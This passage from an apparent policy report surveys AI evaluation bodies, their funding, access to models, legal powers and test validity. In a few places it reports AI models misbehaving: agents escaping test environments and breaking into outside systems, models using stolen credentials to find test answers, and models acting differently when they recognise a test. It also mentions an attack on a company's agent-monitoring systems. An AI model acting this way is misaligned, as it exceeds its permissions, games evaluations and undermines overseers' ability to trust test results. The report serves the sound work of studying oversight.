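Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is closer to what advocates of monitoring want. It opened in Washington in 2019 with $55 million over five years from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its analysts study AI and national security for officials. They translate Chinese policy documents, map scientific publications and count things governments have trouble counting, such as the supply of AI workers. Some of this work would suit the small monitoring team that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind.

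CSET's closeness to government has helped it place staff there as well as circulate its research. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the American intelligence services, and he left CSET in 2021 for a post in the White House. Such moves make officials more likely to use a centre's work, because an official who has worked at the centre knows whom to contact there, but the centre then has to find a new director.

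Two centres at Cambridge study longer-term questions. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 to study dangers that could end or permanently damage civilisation, including AI and engineered diseases. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016, with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Its researchers include philosophers, historians and computer scientists. In 2023 the university grouped both centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity.

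A ten-year research grant is generous, and gives a centre time to train several groups of doctoral students and pursue questions that no ministry is asking yet. At Cambridge, Whittlestone worked on the idea of government monitoring before ChatGPT made ministers want a testing institute and before Britain had one. But a ten-year grant made in the mid-2010s runs out in the mid-2020s, so the centre has to persuade new donors just as its subject has become urgent and crowded.

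### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 and directed it until it closed for reasons other than a lack of money. Its researchers studied the largest dangers and opportunities for humanity, including advanced AI, well before most universities took the subject seriously. Few academic groups have had more influence on how people think about transformative AI. FHI researchers also advised the British Parliament and the United Nations, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

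The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which shut it down in stages. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. These dates come from FHI's closing statement.

Donors had not abandoned the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), but Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had barred it from asking them for money. FHI kept its name but had no means of raising funds, much as the Office of Technology Assessment kept its statute after Congress withdrew its funding. Both institutions ended when their staff left.

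The faculty's reasons are harder to establish because the detailed accounts come from the institute's side. In its closing statement, the institute complained of "increasing administrative headwinds". Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* repeated the phrase when it traced the closure to the faculty's decisions. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at FHI, wrote of "gradual suffocation" in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), and told readers that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete.

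He did not blame only Oxford. According to The Decoder's summary of his report, FHI might have survived if its leaders had put more effort into university politics and a stable relationship with the faculty. This is a guess, but the faculty may have thought FHI fitted poorly in a department meant for teaching and studying philosophy. FHI used money from outside donors to employ some people who worked on biological weapons and computer science, and it wanted to hire faster than university rules allow. The department had to answer for their contracts and conduct, and got little help with its teaching in return.

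Much of FHI's work outlived it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there, became an independent organisation. Jade Leung of UK AISI was one of that centre's early leaders. FHI's closing statement mentions AI laboratories, government agencies and specialised academic centres that now pursue questions FHI once studied nearly alone. If a university centre exists to produce ideas and people, FHI succeeded and little was lost when it closed.

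An evaluation body would have lost more than FHI did. Someone who left FHI could keep working on an idea about AI risk at a new employer. A team that has asked the same questions of every new model for ten years can't be split up so easily, because its value lies in the unbroken series of results and in the staff who remember why they changed a test in the fourth year. FHI is a warning for such teams because it had talent, influence and donors but lacked its host's consent.

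An endowment alone would probably not have saved FHI. A donor can restrict a gift to a stated purpose, which makes closure less attractive because the host cannot spend the money on something else. But the university would still have employed the staff, and a faculty that will not renew contracts can leave an endowed centre with money but no staff. Before signing, donors could ask for a centre that reports to the university's head instead of one department, several years' notice of any closure, and the right to move the fund to another university. AI100 may be safer than FHI was partly because it needs so little from Stanford. It has no large staff of its own, and most of its panellists have jobs elsewhere.

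### What an endowment can pay for

Universities usually spend between 4 and 5 per cent of an endowment each year and reinvest the rest of the return so that the fund keeps up with inflation. At 4.5 per cent, a $25 million endowment provides $1.125 million a year. The endowment needed to support a given annual budget at this rate is the budget divided by 0.045.

| Yearly budget | Comparable to | Endowment needed at 4.5 per cent |
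|---|---|---|
| $1.1 million | A small centre | $25 million |
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation for 2026 | $222 million |
| $11 million | CSET's first grant, spread over five years | $244 million |
| $80 million | UK AISI's basic budget | $1.78 billion |

The last figure is larger than MIT's entire commitment to its college, so an endowed testing institute on the British scale is unlikely. Society does have the money for one. The five technology companies in Understanding AI's charts spent about $2.5 billion a day on capital in the third quarter of 2026.

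A small endowment of $25 million would yield about $5.6 million over five years, more than enough for a panel that meets for a year and writes a report. It could also keep a modest data series going indefinitely. But at $400,000 a year for each tester, it would pay for fewer than three, too few to build a range like Zero Energy.

The 4.5 per cent rule also assumes that costs rise no faster than the fund. Suppose the fund earns 7 per cent a year. After spending 4.5 per cent, it grows by 2.5 per cent, enough to match inflation at the same rate. But if competition for AI researchers raises their salaries by 5 per cent a year, then after 20 years the income will hire only about 62 per cent as many people as at the start.

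Market losses are a smaller worry. If the fund fell by 30 per cent in one year, from $25 million to $17.5 million, the centre's income from it would drop to about $790,000. Many universities soften such losses by applying the spending rate to the fund's average value over several years. With a three-year average, the centre would receive about $1.01 million after the fall and would have time to cut spending without hasty dismissals.

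The stronger case against endowing a centre concerns timing. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million, or $11 million a year for five years. As an endowment, the same sum would have produced about $2.5 million a year indefinitely. With $25 million and a 7 per cent return, a donor could fund a centre that spends $3.6 million a year for ten years, or one that spends $1.125 million in the first year and never runs out of money. If transformative AI is likely to arrive within ten years, and the important decisions come before it, three times as much work now is surely worth more than a small centre that still exists in 2070. If AI will keep changing society for generations, as Horvitz assumed when he asked for a hundred years, someone should still be keeping the record in 2070.

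Donors do not need to agree on the date. One could endow the work that would lose its value if it stopped, such as the archive, the data series and two or three people to maintain them, while others fund tests of current models through grants. Stanford has a similar arrangement, with an endowed study at the centre and faster projects around it, though nobody seems to have planned it that way in 2014.

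### Long horizons, open results and future officials

Advocates of university research most often cite time as its advantage. Academics need not follow a product schedule, and *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) argues that their slower research often produces more innovation than the quick experiments of companies rushing to market. The paper gives no figures for this, but offers as examples the internet, GPS and the core technologies of AI, all of which came from academic or government laboratories. These examples are good evidence that patient research can produce valuable results, but weaker evidence that it suits evaluation, where a result is often most useful in the first month after a model's release.

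University centres have a clearer advantage in open publication. Academics don't need government permission to publish, so the Trump administration could not have stopped a university centre from publishing as easily as it stopped CAISI. For the same reason, Klyman and colleagues hope that academics can be more neutral arbiters in policy debates, provided that they don't depend on AI companies for funding.

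University researchers are free to publish, but publication can be slow. Suppose a university team takes four months to run an uplift study on Larch, the fictional frontier model, and a journal takes nine months to review it. If the developer replaces Larch after a year, the article will describe a model that is no longer sold. AI researchers usually post a draft before review, but officials then have to judge for themselves whether the study is sound.

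Academic incentives are a further difficulty, because universities promote people for original work that carries their name. Good evaluation also requires a lot of repetition, working software and checking other people's results, and tenure committees may give little credit for any of this. Many academics evaluate AI, but they have more reason to invent a new benchmark than to maintain the last one. A government that wants the same test run every quarter for ten years should probably hire its own staff.

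The least disputable advantage of university centres is that they train future officials. Leung and Summerfield, for example, both worked at Oxford before they joined UK AISI. A centre can teach people the subject years before the government knows it needs them. This benefit is easy to miss in any one year's accounts, and a centre that closes after a decade will still have provided it.

### The gap between universities and companies

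Academics invented much of modern AI but no longer have the means to build its most capable systems. Until 2014 they produced more notable machine-learning models each year than companies did. In 2023 companies produced 51 and universities 15, according to Klyman and colleagues. In 2025 companies produced 87 and all other sources combined produced seven, according to *Yapay zekanın güncel durumunu açıklayan 12 grafik*, DonanımHaber's Turkish summary of the 2026 AI Index.

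The main reason is the cost of computing. In 2017 Google spent less than $1,000 training its first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Six years later it spent almost $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra. Universities have bought chips too, but far fewer than companies have. In 2024 Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000.

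By a rough calculation, Princeton's 300 H100s would need more than seven years to train GPT-4, assuming one H100 does the work of three A100s. OpenAI reportedly trained the model on about 25,000 of these older A100 chips for about 100 days, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) puts the cost of the hardware at no less than a few hundred million dollars. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and frontier models have advanced considerably since.

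Higher salaries also draw AI researchers to industry. The average computer science professor in the United States earned $113,000 a year, according to Klyman and colleagues, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta earned $335,000. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because it sets professors in every branch of computing against specialists in the most fashionable one. But the career choices of new graduates are consistent with the pull of higher pay. In 2011 people with new doctorates in AI were equally likely to go into universities or industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 per cent chose industry. Access to computing power also drew them there, because a researcher with eight processors cannot run the experiments that one with thousands can.

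This gap prevents a university from building a frontier model, but the university can still test one because somebody else has already paid for the training. It could comfortably afford the computing for serious evaluation. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on Zero Energy, the yearly income from a $25 million endowment would pay for more than 6,000 runs. The university would struggle to afford the engineers, however, and it would need the developer's permission to test a model without its safeguards or before its release.

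Academics can do some, but not all, of the research on how models come to behave as they do. A few hundred good chips are enough to study the inner workings of many models that anyone can download, but not to check whether a danger appears only in the largest models or to retrain a frontier model with one thing changed. For questions like these, academics have to rely on what developers tell them or go to work for a developer.

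Klyman and colleagues proposed three remedies. They wanted much more public money for academic research, since American agencies allocated $1.5 billion to it in 2021 while the AI industry worldwide invested more than $340 billion. Part of the money would go into shared computers. The United States has a pilot, the National AI Research Resource, and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre offers academics more than 10,000 H100s. On the same rough assumptions as before, the Swiss machine could repeat GPT-4's training in about 12 weeks if no one else were using it. Shared computers on that scale would make a real difference to research, though companies that buy chips by the hundred thousand would still have much more computing power.

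The second remedy was "team science", in which large groups from several disciplines work together as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Universities would have to change how they give credit and award tenure, so that the fortieth author of an important study could still build a career on it. This would cost little compared with supercomputers. It would especially help evaluation, because a good uplift study needs biologists, statisticians, security staff and people who understand the model, and few of them can expect to be first author.

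Klyman and colleagues asked governments to back a new generation of academic institutions, modelled on RAND and the national laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos. Such an institution could pay more than a university department, keep secrets and retain staff for whole careers, while leaving its researchers some academic freedom. Klyman and colleagues work in a field that would receive the money, so their support for the spending should be discounted somewhat. Horvitz and colleagues, most of them also professors, similarly asked for access to computing power and incentives to keep talented people at universities.

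For the narrower purpose of evaluating AI, the order of these remedies should probably be reversed. Officials would learn more about frontier models from a government-backed institution with 50 permanent testers than from another 10,000 chips shared among every science department in the country. The chips are easier to provide, and a minister can open a supercomputer within one term of office. Livermore and Los Alamos developed over decades of steady public funding, and no government has yet promised a university that kind of funding for evaluating AI.

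## Access to models and company information

Even a well-funded, well-staffed testing institute needs access to models, and developers decide how much to give. At the lowest level, an evaluator uses the public product as any customer would. A developer can also give the evaluator access before release, supply a version without safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests), or share the company's internal records. The table uses the fictional model Larch as its example.

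| Access | A question it can answer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Does Larch, as sold, leave allergies out of patients' notes? | Dangers that customers have not yet met |
| Pre-release access | Should the developer fix something before the public gets Larch? | What Larch could do if someone got past its safeguards |
| Safeguards removed | How much could Larch help an attacker? | How the developer trained Larch and uses it internally |
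| Internal records | Has Larch misbehaved inside the company, and is it speeding up work on its successor? | Anything the company never wrote down |

Customer access is enough for most of the monitoring Whittlestone and Clark proposed, but some models never go on general sale. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations it had vetted. The wider public got Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model with stricter protections in cybersecurity and biology, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı*. An evaluator with access to Fable could test whether those protections held, but not what the model could do without them.

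If a model completes only two of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards on, it may lack the skill, or the safeguards may be working. If it completes 60 when retested without safeguards, a single jailbreak could give the public a capable hacking tool, whereas a jailbreak would matter much less if it completes only three. Testing without safeguards is also risky. Dünya reported that Claude Mythos 5 was running without them when it took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a UK AISI test.

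Only internal records show what happened between tests. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. An outside tester might have found the gap on a given day but could not have known how long it had lasted.

Evaluators can also test a company's internal defences. METR is a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to its publication list, *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and the research group Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI.

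### Britain loses and regains early access

In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The testing arrangement was voluntary, and the US government had already restricted foreign access in June, when it used export controls to bar foreign citizens from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after officials found a jailbreak. Anthropic then withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani outlet's retelling of a Financial Times story.

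Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access to it. UK AISI still had access to at least one other company's models, as it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, mentioned that test in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He added that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

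On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted that Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety.

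Press accounts differ on why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, and that some also suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, though the newspaper had no confirmation. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that the White House request was the cause. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request so far. Anthropic declined to comment, though its launch announcement had said it was working with the US government to widen access.

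A senior official told Politico that the White House made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Politico thought the request forced the developers to either give up a valued tester or displease the White House, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

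The request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban. But the delay could have had the same effect, because a company might release its model as soon as the American tests ended. If CAISI ran those tests, the larger institute would have had to wait for the smaller one to finish.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and announced the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. In a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, he was asked how long this would last and replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so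 at least one developer gave it early access after the reversal.

Voluntary access across a border therefore depends on decisions by both the developer and its government, and having a budget several times CAISI's did not secure either decision for UK AISI. Britain could make early testing a legal condition of selling a model there. This would give it some power over popular products but none over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. If Washington forbade a developer to share a model, the developer could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market. A written agreement between the two governments, with a set number of days for British tests, would address the problem more directly. An American president could still abandon the agreement, but that would be more public than making a request to two companies.

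### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 drew on more access than almost any other work outsiders have published. On 20 October METR published a review of the discussion of misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment here means the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic had raised its own rating of that risk from "very low" to "low".

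Two more documents followed on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Over about 11 weeks, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, and records of computing power and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews and met frequently with two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers. These details come from METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

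METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models since July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It completed two of them between August and October, around the time METR was doing its work. A tester waiting for a release date could not have learned this, so a government that has only pre-release access may know nothing about the most capable model in existence if the developer is using it internally and has not decided whether to sell it.

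The other November document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how much a private version can add. Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

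The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but "not yet" sounds more reassuring than "roughly two". METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models.

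### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's findings did depend on the removed material.

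Readers can still check some of the argument. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which fits the headline claim. But the scores use Anthropic's own version of a public index, and thezvi points out that the scores of the released models alone could be read as one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The scores that rule out this reading come from models that outsiders cannot run. If Anthropic releases those models, other researchers can repeat the tests.

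Readers can also compare some of the published figures. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, yet METR estimated that progress had only doubled. Both could be true, since a researcher may write code much faster and still wait for experiments to finish, or the employees may have overestimated their productivity. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

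METR's analysis of bottlenecks is harder to judge. METR saw no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times as more information arrived. Anthropic redacted the details, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A second team could test that judgement only if Anthropic gave it the same access.

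Readers also cannot tell what METR missed. Anthropic's staff collected much of the data, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. Even a careful evaluator can only request missing information if it knows that information is missing.

A report can also leave out evidence without redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on unpublished tests and internal monitoring, although the company had made no specific redactions that it asked METR to comment on.

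METR was able to publish more from an earlier exercise. In February and March 2026 it assessed the danger of AI agents acting against the companies that use them, with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. They also approved which non-public evidence METR could release, but METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR may have been able to publish more because evidence about dangerous agents, though embarrassing, is less useful to competitors than evidence about faster research.

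### Trade secrets, leaks and delay

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason deserves more weight than a company's wish to protect its profits, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would increase the danger.

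This argument against publishing the evidence does not rule out showing it to a government. Bank supervisors routinely read loan records that a bank's competitors never see. A testing institute could review confidential evidence in the same way, with security-cleared staff and criminal penalties for leaks, then publish its conclusions and how confident it is in them without the technical details. The public would still have to trust the people who saw the evidence, but those people could include a second team of cleared experts.

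Staff turnover makes it harder to protect company information. Under Kratsios's plan for "tours of duty", a tester might read one developer's training methods and join a rival the following year. An institute could reserve the most sensitive records for permanent employees, or require a waiting period before a tester joins a competitor. Either rule would make recruitment harder for an institute that already pays less than industry.

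Developers also have reason to worry about theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A stolen key to a model without safeguards would be far more serious. To test such models, evaluators could work in a secure facility on computers with no outside connection. They seldom need a copy of the model, since they can send it tasks while it runs on the developer's machines.

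If UK AISI ran its tests at a developer's office, the developer might learn enough about them to train its next model to pass. A government building with a secure link to the developer's model would protect the tests better. Developers would still have security problems if they kept evaluators out. ITPro reported that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, which gave the company a list of weaknesses to repair.

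Delay costs a developer money. A developer that replaces its best model every two months would lose almost a quarter of that time to a two-week wait. A fixed testing period would limit this cost. UK AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. A government could promise to finish within ten working days, counted from when the evaluators have a working model, so that a developer could not use up the period by sending the documents late.

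Ten days would be too short for an investigation like METR's. Evaluators could review internal records on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, without delaying any release. If they found something alarming, they could then ask for an urgent test.

### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

UK AISI, CAISI and METR have no legal power to compel developers to share models or information, though some other public bodies do. Mint's *White House wants US review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes de Zoete explaining that "trusted relationships" let UK AISI test the models that matter.

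| Who has legal powers | What they can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, and access to a model for an evaluation | Covers models on the EU market |
| Chinese regulators | Explanations of training data and algorithms | Covers services offered to the public in China |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of internal risks | Cannot test models |
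| Committees of the US Congress | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | Few technical staff |

The EU has the broadest of these powers for evaluation. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses, by up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission will also need people who know what to ask for, and METR already gives its AI Office technical assistance. But the Act may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

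California's SB 53 covers part of that gap. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is a small sum for a company the size of Anthropic. Because developers write the summaries themselves, the state cannot see what they leave out, which is also a weakness of Anthropic's public August report.

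The US government briefly had stronger powers to obtain company information. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests, and in 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making such reports routine. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's models from foreigners, but those controls do little to help anyone learn how the models work.

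A company that expects a legal demand for information may write less down and answer through its lawyers. A statute could not easily have produced the help METR got from the two Anthropic researchers, who spent weeks explaining their data. But Anthropic chose how open to be, and its competitors do not have to match it. A legal minimum would at least let outsiders criticise other developers, not only the most open one. McCandlish has said that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators to work inside the company, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government evaluators there by law.

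Congress already has the power to subpoena Anthropic. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that it do so, and thezvi endorsed the idea. A committee could ask for METR's unredacted report and read it in a closed session, with cleared experts to explain the technical parts. Members would see the missing evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals, provided nobody on the committee leaked it.

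## Measuring validly and reporting in time

Access to models and confidential records helps officials only if the tests are sound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, never did. A regulator would like to conclude from this that Astra will also stay within its limits when customers use it.

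Validity is the extent to which a test score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) distinguish internal from external validity in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (GPAI is the EU's abbreviation for general-purpose AI). A test has internal validity if its result is true of the test setting and doesn't come from poor methods, and external validity if the result is a good guide to what the model does elsewhere.

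Astra's perfect score could mislead in two ways. If OpenAI had run only 50 cases, a model that broke the rules 6 per cent of the time would have had about one chance in 20 of a perfect score. With 5,000 cases, luck would hardly matter, but the score would still be a poor guide to ordinary use if Astra behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

### Saturated tests and leaked questions

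A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them or measure further progress. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was saturated in 14 months. Most of its authors were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and turned it into a question whose answer a computer can check. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the models tested had together solved three of the 50 problems, and Epoch wrote that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) gives this history and the first and last scores below. The other two scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by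 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Date | Leading model's score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| January 2026 | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Original |
| June 2026 | 88% (Claude Fable 5) | Corrected |
| September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Corrected |

The problem set changed partway through because many of the questions were faulty. OpenAI found more errors than it expected while testing its models, so Epoch AI used two AI models to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the 12 June update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven.

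Faulty questions may therefore explain some of the low early scores, but not most of the rise. Even with credit for all 19 faulty problems, the best model of July 2025 would have scored below 50 per cent.

Astra's 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, so a more capable model could improve on it by only one problem. Tier 4 is still good evidence that AI can solve very hard mathematics problems, but a body would need another test to measure further progress. Epoch already has one. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes it as 68 significant problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each problem within a fixed budget, and Astra did so for two of them.

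Scores also rise when test questions leak into training data, as the Ada Lovelace Institute warned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. Models' output overlapped word for word with the benchmark by up to 35 per cent, against 18 per cent for similar tasks from other coding tests. The report also cites a study in which rewording questions lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 65 per cent.

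FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for their development and has exclusive access to some of them, which is a reason to treat its own scores with some caution. This access matters less for judging AI's mathematical ability overall, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent without it.

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Evaluators must now keep the answers from the model during the test as well as from the developer beforehand.

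*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. It recommends private question sets under strict access controls, tests with new questions every month, and software that generates questions as the test runs. All of this requires permanent staff. New questions also make scores harder to compare across years, since a lower score might mean a weaker model or a harder test. An institute could keep some secret questions from the old set in each new one and compare models on those.

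### Drawing out ability, and models that recognise tests

A low score may also mean that the evaluator did not bring out the model's full ability. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it with software that OpenAI had built around the model, but 62.7 per cent in the benchmark's standard set-up, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

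Live Science reported this gap as a reason to distrust the higher figure. That distrust is justified when comparing Astra with rival models, because the rivals could not use the same software. But a regulator worried about misuse should pay more attention to the 99.9 per cent, since a determined attacker can build special software too.

Evaluators can also understate a model's ability by accident when they set a token budget that models outgrow. In November 2025 Epoch raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because models were increasingly exceeding the old one (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). Safeguards can hide ability as well. Paskov and colleagues criticised Meta for testing how readily Llama 3 complied with harmful requests without also testing the model with its safeguards removed, even though a little extra training could remove them cheaply.

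Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. The test in question measured whether agents respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

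The models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57 to 84 per cent of the test runs, depending on the model, but in only 5 to 24 per cent of the real cases. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in an evaluation, performance did not change significantly. Performance depended on what the model thought the test was for. The success rate was 61.3 per cent in runs where the reasoning identified the purpose correctly, and 22.8 per cent where the model took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it then treated a genuine warning as a trick. The study covered only six models and matched the tests to real cases only approximately, but when the researchers deliberately changed the stated purpose, performance moved in the expected direction.

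A small experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one environment, and peralice called the work very tentative.

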